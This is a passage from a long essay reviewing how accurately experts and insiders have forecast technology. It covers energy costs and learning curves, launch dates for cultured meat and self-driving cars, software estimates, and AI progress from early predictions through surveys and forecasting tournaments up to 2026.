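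He also doubted the comparison with random guesses. Mullins estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. But the experts succeeded only 17% of the time, and her test showed only that this was not clearly worse than guessing. Her estimate for guessing was also too high, because it assumed that every event would happen within 59 years. If only 56% of events happen, as in her collection, a guess succeeds about 12% of the time, which is less often than the experts did.

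Vagueness is a less serious problem for comparisons within one study. Mullins's team gave vague words fixed meanings, so "several" meant four to ten and "likely" meant that an event would happen. Such definitions are arbitrary, but they leave analysts less room to favour one group. Still, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. Fixed definitions also don't solve Muehlhauser's problem of cause and effect. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a method's results could reflect the people who chose it or the subjects they chose.

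A few old exercises allow a better comparison with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in twenty, so the result is modest evidence of foresight.

The advantage of computing and information technology is better supported, because it appears in all three studies despite their different forecasters, graders and rules. Japan's first two surveys also showed it, though only for full realisation. It also supports readers who objected, in a LessWrong forum discussion of Muehlhauser's article, to asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible in general. The answer depends on the kind of question, and forecasters seem to do better when they have a steady trend to follow. To test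 whether insiders improve on the trend, their forecasts would have to be compared with simple extrapolations made at the same time.

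## Engineers and companies forecasting cost, performance and launch dates, 2008 to 2026

Energy researchers have compared experts' cost estimates with simple extrapolations for the same technologies and found that specialists in wind power and several other fields were too cautious. In the same years, companies developing cultured meat and self-driving cars announced launch dates that were much too early. Insiders can evidently be too cautious and too optimistic within one decade, so it matters which kinds of forecast err in which direction.

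### How to extrapolate a falling cost

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Total production here means every unit ever made, not a year's output. The review *Water electrolysis* gives the usual formula, which in simplified form is

price = starting price × (total production ÷ starting total production)^(−b)

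The forecaster estimates b from past prices. The percentage fall per doubling of total production, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). With a learning rate of 28%, b is about 0.47. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage would then cost $72 after one doubling, $52 after two, $37 after three and $27 after four. The forecaster still has to estimate how long those doublings will take, which depends on sales.

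A simpler rule, a general form of Moore's law, predicts that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, Wright's law and Moore's law both predict a 20% fall every two years. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies, using only the data available at earlier dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

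A modeller can also forecast a range, making it wider the more irregularly costs fell in the past. None of this uses knowledge of the engineering, so an engineer who knows that factories are about to adopt a cheaper process should, in principle, forecast costs more accurately.

### Wind power became cheaper than experts expected

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for numerical estimates with ranges. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California led one on wind power in 2015. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports the answers of 163 experts, whose median forecasts were for the cost of each unit of electricity from a typical new wind farm to fall by 24–30% by 2030. This cost includes construction, maintenance and finance. The experts also gave a low estimate, with a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower, and a high estimate,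 with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) checked the early part of these forecasts in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Berkeley Lab wrote that the 2015 experts "got it wrong". Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% on land and 28–49% at sea, about as much as the experts had expected over sixteen years. Costs were below even the typical expert's low estimate.

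The organisers had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, but for onshore wind farms those changes explained only a small part of the gap. Many governments had replaced fixed payments for wind power with auctions, which forced developers to compete on price. Turbines also grew faster than expected. The experts thought the typical European offshore turbine would grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, but by 2019 it had reached 7, almost half the expected growth in less than a third of the time. They had therefore underestimated the engineering, which was close to many respondents' own work, as well as the market.

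One outcome below a 10% bound is weak evidence of a general bias, since it should happen to a well-calibrated expert one time in ten. Onshore and offshore wind costs depend on many of the same suppliers and lenders, so the two misses are not independent. The forecasts were also checked at the end of five years of cheap credit. Interest rates and material prices rose after 2021, and in 2023 the Danish developer Ørsted cancelled two large wind projects off New Jersey. The 2015 forecasts for 2030 may prove less cautious than they looked in 2019.

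For onshore wind, a simple extrapolation would have done no better than the experts, because past learning rates were 10–20%, while the fall in costs from 2014 to 2019 implied 35–46%. For offshore wind, the experts did better. Some studies found that offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so an extrapolation would probably have shown further increases, while the experts correctly expected costs to fall.

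Wiser and colleagues found that the more accurate experts had expected lower costs than the others and had left a wider gap between their low and median estimates. Those with broad knowledge of wind farms did better on onshore wind than specialists in components, and a group the organisers had picked out as leading experts did better on offshore wind. The type of employer made no difference. However, when costs fall further than almost anyone expects, the most optimistic people will score best even if they were only lucky. It would take several more outcomes to show that these experts had better judgement.

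In a new survey in 2020, 140 experts expected the cost of wind power to fall by 37–49% by 2050. These percentages were similar to those in the 2015 survey, but they applied to a much lower starting cost, so the forecasts for 2050 were about half the earlier ones. The forecasts for onshore wind implied a learning rate of about 13%. The experts had taken the recent fall in costs into account but expected progress to return to its earlier pace.

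### Experts and models across six technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies for which they had both experts' forecasts and observed costs, and calculated what four statistical models, based on either total production or time, would have forecast from data available in earlier years. They then compared both sets of forecasts with 2019 costs.

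According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. The models' 90% ranges were also much more likely to contain that cost. A wider range is more likely to do so, and for 2030 the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, but width can't explain why the models' medians were also closer.

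For five of the six technologies, the median cost forecasts from both the experts and the models were too high. The models were formulas fitted to past costs, so temperament alone does not explain the experts' caution. Meng and colleagues thought that government policies and market changes had probably sped up progress across the energy sector. They also warned that the comparison covered only a few technologies, whose costs tend to move together, over ten years at most.

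The comparison may also make experts look more cautious than they are, because it could include only technologies with an observed cost in 2019. Researchers have also asked experts about the future cost of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations or factories for storage underground. A technology that companies have hardly built has no typical market cost to check forecasts against, and the experts' most optimistic forecasts may be about such technologies.

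Forecasts for truck batteries missed by even more. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, which point to a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024. The paper instead recommends Wright's law, which gives $27 for 2050 at the 28% learning rate used in the example above. That rate fits past prices almost perfectly, but fitting past prices is much easier than forecasting future ones. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of hydrogen equipment, shows that several reasonable versions of the method can give quite different projections from the same learning rate. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

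### Launch dates for cultured meat and self-driving cars

Cultured meat is grown from animal cells in tanks. In 2021 the American magazine Mother Jones compiled 186 public predictions of when cultured meat would reach the market, mostly from companies in the industry. A researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, extended the list to 273. Of the 84 predictions that had come due, 9 were correct.

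If the dates had been well-judged medians, about 42 of the 84 predictions should have come true. That comparison is a little unfair, because the predictions that come due first are the ones with the earliest dates. A 2013 prediction that cultured meat would take twenty years could not yet have failed in 2021. But even counting the predictions not yet due, the 75 failures make up more than a quarter of the full list.

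The American company Hampton Creek said in 2017 that it would sell cultured meat by the end of 2018. It made its first sale, under a new name, in December 2020, at a restaurant in Singapore. A two-year delay is modest for a new kind of food, but many investors and journalists had supermarket sales in mind, and this sale was at a single restaurant.

For self-driving cars, the record consists mainly of well-known announcements, and people remember the failures best. These are some of the dates that developers gave:

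| Developer and year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened rides with no driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None on sale by 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in large numbers for taxi services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint developer, in 2022 |
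| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale driverless taxi service in 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco from 2022; the company stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020 | Small service in Austin from 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat |

A generous grader could count Google's forecast as correct, because in 2017 Waymo invited families in Phoenix to use its cars with a safety driver at the wheel. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, most of them in a few American cities. The developers who said driverless taxis were possible were right, but most gave dates that were years too early, and several had given up before others succeeded.

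Some insiders were more careful. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions. Toyota had invested less in driverless taxis than some of its rivals, so he too had an interest in what people believed. Still, his warning shows that insiders were not always optimistic. A collection of public dates will lean towards optimism, probably because people who expect a product to take thirty years, or never to work, seldom found a company or announce a launch.

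### Both errors in the same British scenarios

In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025) at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research centre, compared more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2002 to 2009 with what had happened by 2022. They found both optimism and caution in the same documents. A scenario is a description of a possible future rather than a forecast, and many of these started from a target for cutting emissions. Still, people at the time considered them plausible, so they show which technologies energy researchers thought would be ready.

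According to Gharde's summary of the results in *The promise and the proof* (2025), most of the scenarios assumed that coal-fired power stations with carbon capture would be operating at scale by 2022. Britain built no such stations, and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Many scenarios also projected that hydrogen would heat homes or power vehicles by 2022, but its use is still largely confined to industry. Every scenario with data on electric transport projected more of it than there was in 2022, when electricity supplied 2% of the energy for transport within Britain.

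But most of the scenarios underestimated renewable energy, which grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2022. They also overestimated demand. Britain's energy use fell from 147 to 116 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and only one scenario came close to that. The demand comparison is rough, because Gharde and colleagues estimated each scenario's demand in 2022 by drawing a straight line from its starting year to 2050. Better efficiency reduced demand, but so did slow economic growth and the move of some manufacturing abroad.

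The reviewers were partly assessing scenarios from their own institution, Tyndall. The only scenario that came close on demand was Tyndall's, and the reviewers favour policies to reduce demand. Their findings on coal were unfavourable to Tyndall, though, because every Tyndall scenario kept coal in use until 2050.

At a workshop in February 2026, ten experts discussed why the scenarios had gone wrong. A report also titled *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) describes their disagreement. A climate policy researcher argued that carbon capture had mainly served to delay regulation. An energy modeller countered that it had been reasonable to expect the technology to succeed, because oil companies had used the components for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A specialist in the technology pointed out that the term covers many systems at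 different stages of readiness.

The modeller may be right about the components, but someone also has to pay for a working power station to capture and store its carbon. In 2015 the British government cancelled a £1 billion competition to fund the first plants. Like the space panel in 1964, the scenario writers had assumed continued public spending. The policy researcher's explanation may apply to some companies, but it fits the scenarios less well. Tyndall's researchers included carbon capture in most of their scenarios, though they wanted deep cuts in emissions and had no obvious reason to help delay them.

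Most scenario writers were modellers and policy researchers, and so outsiders to carbon capture engineering. Companies that built the plants had mixed results. In Mississippi, the cost of Southern Company's Kemper project rose from under $3 billion to about $7.5 billion, and in 2017 the company gave up on the coal and carbon capture part. That year the Petra Nova project in Texas, which added carbon capture to an existing coal plant, started on time and within budget.

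### Programmers estimating their own work

Forecasters may choose public dates and government scenarios for strategic reasons. An experiment with software professionals largely avoids this problem. For *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke hired twenty developers to complete the same five programming tasks. Before each task, the developers read the specification and estimated how long the work would take them. They had to get each solution accepted before moving on, so they couldn't meet their estimates by handing in poor work.

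The estimates were slightly optimistic. The median error was 14% of the time the task actually took, so developers would typically have estimated about 8.6 hours for a task that took ten. They were much worse at judging how reliable their estimates were. Most said there was at least a 60% chance that the actual time would be within 10% of their estimate, but only 15% of the tasks came that close.

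Jørgensen and colleagues then tested what could identify the more optimistic of two developers. Optimism on earlier tasks was the best predictor, identifying the right person 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence came second, as the more confident developer was also the more optimistic 61% of the time. A manager who trusts the most confident programmer is therefore slightly more likely to get a late project. These percentages are rough because the study had only twenty participants.

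Estimates seem to be further off for whole projects than for single tasks. Jørgensen and Faugli, in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, cite an average cost overrun of about 30% for software projects. On the same scale, the typical error in the experiment was about 16%. A project has more parts that can go wrong, and its first estimate may also have been part of a bid for a contract. The developers in the experiment also had quick feedback, whereas a company launching its first product has no earlier launch to learn from. After underestimating one task, the developers tended to be less optimistic about the next, though differences between the tasks could also explain this.

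### Why some forecasts are too cautious and others too optimistic

One explanation is that insiders underestimate progress in mass-produced goods and overestimate it in large projects. Manufacturers of solar panels and batteries make millions of units and can improve the process as they go, whereas the builder of a nuclear power station may wait a decade to apply what it has learned. The French company EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and expected to finish in 2012 at a cost of €3.3 billion. The reactor started supplying electricity in December 2024, by which time the cost had roughly quadrupled.

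Forecasts for 2030 suggest the same division. Meng and colleagues found that models forecast lower costs than experts did for technologies made of many small, repeated units, and higher costs for other technologies. If the models are right, experts are still overestimating costs for the first group and underestimating them for the second.

Cultured meat and self-driving cars don't fit this explanation, because their developers intended to mass-produce them. What they had in common with carbon capture was that nobody was yet selling the product in quantity. The cases so far divide more neatly on that point:

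| Forecast | Where it appeared | Already selling in quantity? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power costs | Confidential survey | Yes | Cautious |
| Truck battery prices | Published forecasts | Yes | Cautious |
| British renewable energy | Published scenarios | On a small scale | Cautious |
| British coal plants with carbon capture | Published scenarios | No | Optimistic |
| Flamanville reactor | Company plan | No, a new design | Optimistic |
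| Cultured meat | Public statements | No | Optimistic |
| Self-driving taxis | Public statements | No | Optimistic |

Offshore wind costs had not been falling when the experts answered in 2015, yet they still forecast too small a drop. Experts can therefore be too cautious about future costs even without a steady downward trend behind them. However, developers were already installing turbines at sea and could learn from each project.

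A second explanation is that insiders do worse on launch dates than on costs, but the type of question seems to matter less than whether the product already exists. A launch needs every essential part to be ready. If five parts each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of each other, the chance that all five will be is only 33%. An engineer who judges each part correctly but forgets to combine the risks will give a date that is too early. With costs, a cheaper blade can offset an expensive tower. But at Flamanville the cost forecast was as optimistic as the date. And scenario writers were too cautious about the growth of British renewables, although Tichy's theory would predict optimism about how far a technology will spread.

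The third possibility is that people are more optimistic in public than in a confidential survey. Wiser's survey organisers promised not to link answers to names, while a company announcing a launch wants to attract investors and staff. Still, Japan's panels answered anonymously and were badly wrong about energy in the 1970s, and the programmers were optimistic even though they had nothing to sell. Publication alone doesn't produce optimism either, since the public truck battery forecasts were much too cautious. A direct test would be to ask the same engineers for a date in confidence and compare it with the date their company announces.

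Outsiders who publish lists of exciting inventions can do badly too. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had named as coming breakthroughs. After ten to fifteen years, only four had passed $10 billion in sales, though some useful inventions would never reach that figure. A magazine does not depend on any one of these products as a start-up does, so a financial stake in the technology is not the only source of such errors. Anyone who chooses technologies for their promise, before they have customers, will choose many that fail.

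These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them fully. Most of the public launch dates were for products that did not yet exist, while the best cost surveys covered products that had already succeeded.

Organisers may learn more by asking insiders about the technology than about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind farms and solar thermal plants, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs. The experts already knew how those technologies had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. New kinds of geothermal plant, which few companies have built, will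 be a harder test.

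## AI researchers forecasting AI before ChatGPT, 1956 to 2022

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research with a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. For decades its researchers had little to sell, as was the case for the developers of self-driving cars and cultured meat. Like those developers, several of the field's founders predicted advances much too early. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers show much less optimism, and by 2022 those researchers were too cautious about language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT.

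### The founders' predictions

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late |
| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will find and prove an important new theorem within ten years | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, 28 years late |
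| Simon, 1960 | By 1980, machines will have the technical ability to do every job that people do | Wrong in 1980, and machines still can't do every job |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person will more probably than not exist by 2000 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Wrong by the 1990s |

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources to find out whether AI deserved its reputation for hype. He thought that people often exaggerate how bold the predictions were. For example, Simon wrote in the same passage as his 1960 forecast that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so Simon's technical claim was about as bold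 as it sounds.

Muehlhauser had a stronger case against a famous 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky reportedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. An auditor should leave that prediction out, because Minsky denied making it and the article misspelt the name of the robot it described and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

I. J. Good, a mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, kept changing his forecast of when machine intelligence would grow explosively. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had slipped sixteen years in eight, faster than those of Japan's materials panels. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, responded to disappointment by widening his range. According to a later account by the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had started the project hoping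 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 he said it would take between five and 500 years, which was less overconfident but too wide a range to be of much use for planning.

Others were less optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, remained unconvinced after hearing McCarthy at a 1961 panel discussion. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programming methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judged this critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but Dreyfus also belittled chess programs, and he lost to one in 1967.

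One of these three sceptics was an insider and two were outsiders. They don't show that outsiders generally judged better, because Muehlhauser was looking for sceptics and already knew what had happened. He also read a 1961 attack on AI by the librarian Mortimer Taube and found its arguments poor.

### What a poll of the field found in 1972

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results only as a graph. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the numbers behind it for one question, which asked how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human:

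| Answer | Respondents | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 |

The answers add up to 63, so four people presumably skipped the question. Seventeen of the 63 gave dates that turned out to be far too early. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first ChatGPT was well below adult level at many tasks. By December 2026 the best models were better than most adults at mathematics and programming, but robots were still much less reliable than people at everyday physical work. If adult intelligence includes physical skill, the median was too early by at least four years, which is a small error for a fifty-year forecast.

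The poll offered only a few answer choices, so the median is rough. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have chosen "50". Even so, these researchers expected a longer wait than respondents in almost all later surveys, who typically said 30 to 40 years.

Sotala used the 1972 poll to suggest that most experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions. The comparison is not quite fair to the founders, who made most of their forecasts before 1970. In 1966 an official American report found that computers could not usefully translate scientific texts, and the government stopped funding the work. Many researchers had become cautious by 1972, and the field as a whole may have been more hopeful in 1960. RAND's 1964 automation panel, which included people from outside AI research, expected a machine with an IQ above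 150 by 1990.

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as something a few decades away. The common belief that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years comes mostly from predictions by a few people in the field's first two decades. A second boom in the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders, and some of these saved companies a lot of money. In 1984, near the height of that boom, senior researchers held a public discussion to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

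### The database of predictions and its error

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to compare experts' predictions with non-experts'. (This is Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, not the Armstrong who reviewed expert forecasting in 1980.) They used 257 predictions about AI collected for a Californian research institute now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

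Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen old predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found no sign that experts predicted better than non-experts. They also found no support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

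Armstrong and Sotala's main finding rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, in which exactly 62 entries were "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread this column. Their division counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each as both expert and non-expert, and the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article as an expert. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI experts forecast differently from other people.

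Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Its staff removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries from the original list, including whole surveys entered as single predictions, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. They then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on, separating researchers who aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities, from other AI researchers. The middle column below comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and the last column comes from a new analysis that Armstrong gave Grace.

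| Group | Median date in predictions since 2000 (number of forecasters) | Share expecting AI in 10–25 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 (13) | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 (16) | 27% |
| Futurists | 2030 (6) | 47% |
| Others | 2101 (6) | 13% |

The groups differ a good deal after all, although they are very small. As in the European surveys, the people closest to the goal were more optimistic than colleagues doing related work. But futurists, most of whom didn't build AI systems, gave equally early dates, so inside knowledge can't be the whole explanation. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it or write about it. None of the median dates has arrived yet, so the table doesn't show which group was most accurate, but after the progress of the past four years, 2101 looks much too late.

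The dataset also helps show whether insiders are more optimistic in public than in surveys, a question that forecasts of energy costs and launch dates left open. AI Impacts compared the dataset's public predictions with seven surveys of similar people. In three, the survey's median date was 7 to 23 years later than the public median, and in the other four the dates were about the same. This is some evidence that public predictions lean early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests this is because optimists are more likely to become experts and publishers prefer optimistic predictions. People who choose to speak publicly, as leaders of AI laboratories do today, are not a random sample of experts.

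The collection was not a random sample either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: a handful of founders, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collection. Anyone who relies on the insiders who are easiest to hear runs the same risk. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded his own AI predictions and got a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than answering 50% every time. He did worse where he had relied on conversations with a few very optimistic experts.

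### The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

Grace and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, to hear from more than the volunteers. About a fifth, 352 people, replied. The survey, described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), covered human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each of the 32, some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

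Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the milestones in February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened, where the respondents' probabilities implied about 9. Eight milestones had median dates early enough to have come due under his rule, and four of those had happened, which is exactly what well-judged medians should produce. Another six had happened ahead of their dates:

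| Result by February 2023 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Due and achieved | Winning at poker; grouping unfamiliar objects; sorting very long lists; answering simple factual questions |
| Due but not achieved | Winning at StarCraft; winning at Angry Birds; learning Atari games in 20 minutes; folding laundry |
| Achieved early (median date 2026) | Transcribing speech; writing simple Python programs; answering open-ended factual questions; answering questions with no settled answer; explaining its moves in a game; making a new video of a scene |

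The panel's median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore tested how the score would change if the respondents had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. Both changes made the score worse, so the panel had no strong bias towards dates that were too early or too late.

A score of 0.21 is weaker evidence of insight into which milestones would come first. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. Levermore's method rounded down many of the respondents' probabilities, which probably made their score slightly worse. He also had no forecasts from outsiders for the same milestones. The first large tournament to put AI questions to both groups took place in 2022.

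The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He counted six milestones that the panel had expected too early and six too late, and called the overall result "just right". The respondents had expected AI to write a good high school essay in 2023, and it did. Alexander's count is approximate, because one table in the article lists speech transcription and the video task as achieved and another lists them as not yet achieved.

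### Why most experts were still surprised

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, asking mostly different respondents the same questions. By Alexander's count, nine milestones then arrived earlier than the new median dates and none arrived late. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the panel expected that milestone in 2027.

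Respondents may have read the milestones more strictly than the graders did, which would explain part of this. The first ChatGPT made many factual mistakes, so a researcher could reasonably have denied that it answered questions "better than an expert". But the poker result was widely reported, so many respondents evidently did not follow parts of AI outside their own, just as a specialist in computer vision might know little more about poker programs than an outsider.

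Alexander suspected that the respondents were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded. If people always say "about six years" for a moderately hard task, they will look accurate if they happen to be asked six years before AI can do it, but not if they are asked six months before. In the six years between the surveys, the typical median date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the original date and always predicting the same wait. On this view, the 2016 panel's success was partly luck.

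In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for a foundation that funded AI safety research, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models had surprised most experts. She accepted that the 2016 panel was reasonably well calibrated, but said that progress had been slower than the panel expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Levermore's grades show the same split. All four overdue milestones involved games or laundry, while five of the six early ones involved language or code. These errors cancelled out across the full list, so the panel could be right on average even though language models surprised the researchers who followed them.

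The balance therefore depended on which milestones the organisers chose. About a third of the list concerned games and robots. If the list had included fewer of those and more milestones in writing and programming, the researchers would have looked too cautious.

Cotra also cited a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised in 2021 on a set of hard school mathematics problems called MATH. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, and Steinhardt had expected even less. The best model solved 50%. Many academics also told Cotra in private that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, had surprised them. Such recollections are weaker evidence than dated forecasts, but both suggest that AI progressed faster than expected.

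Since Levermore and Alexander wrote, the panel's forecasts have come to look even more cautious. Its two latest median dates in 2016 were for milestones in mathematics. It expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. AI systems reached the first milestone by late 2025 and the second by 2026, which the panel had given only a 10% chance of happening within ten years.

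### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and by 2016 he was working at both Google and the University of Toronto. That November he told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had more than 400 in 2025, about 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

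Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. By 2020 Google researchers had built a system that, in a published test, matched or beat radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms, and hospitals now use many AI tools for reading scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out biopsies and advise other doctors. Regulators have to approve each tool, and someone must take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton was an insider in image recognition but not in hospitals, and he made the mistake Tichy described of overlooking the obstacles between a working invention and its use. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

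Hinton's forecast would have been bad career advice. An American who ignored it and started medical school in 2016 could have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025, when many hospitals were short of them.

The researchers in the 2016 survey gave much later dates when they were asked about jobs instead of tasks. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2061. Others first considered particular occupations and then estimated when machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 2138, even though a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

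## Forecasting contests on AI progress, 2022 to 2026

People who checked the accuracy of older surveys rarely had forecasts from insiders and outsiders on the same questions. From 2022, organisers of tournaments and panels put identical questions about AI to specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, and the answers to some of those questions are now known. All three groups usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and programming, though the specialists were closer in the first large contest. People forecasting what AI could do in their own line of work sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it.

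### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ran from June to October, ending just before ChatGPT came out. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, so it rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. It also wanted to know whether the best forecasters on short-term questions took a particular view of the long-term risks.

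By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

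Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Specialists have little chance to use their knowledge on such questions. Equal accuracy over all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI.

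### Four questions about AI

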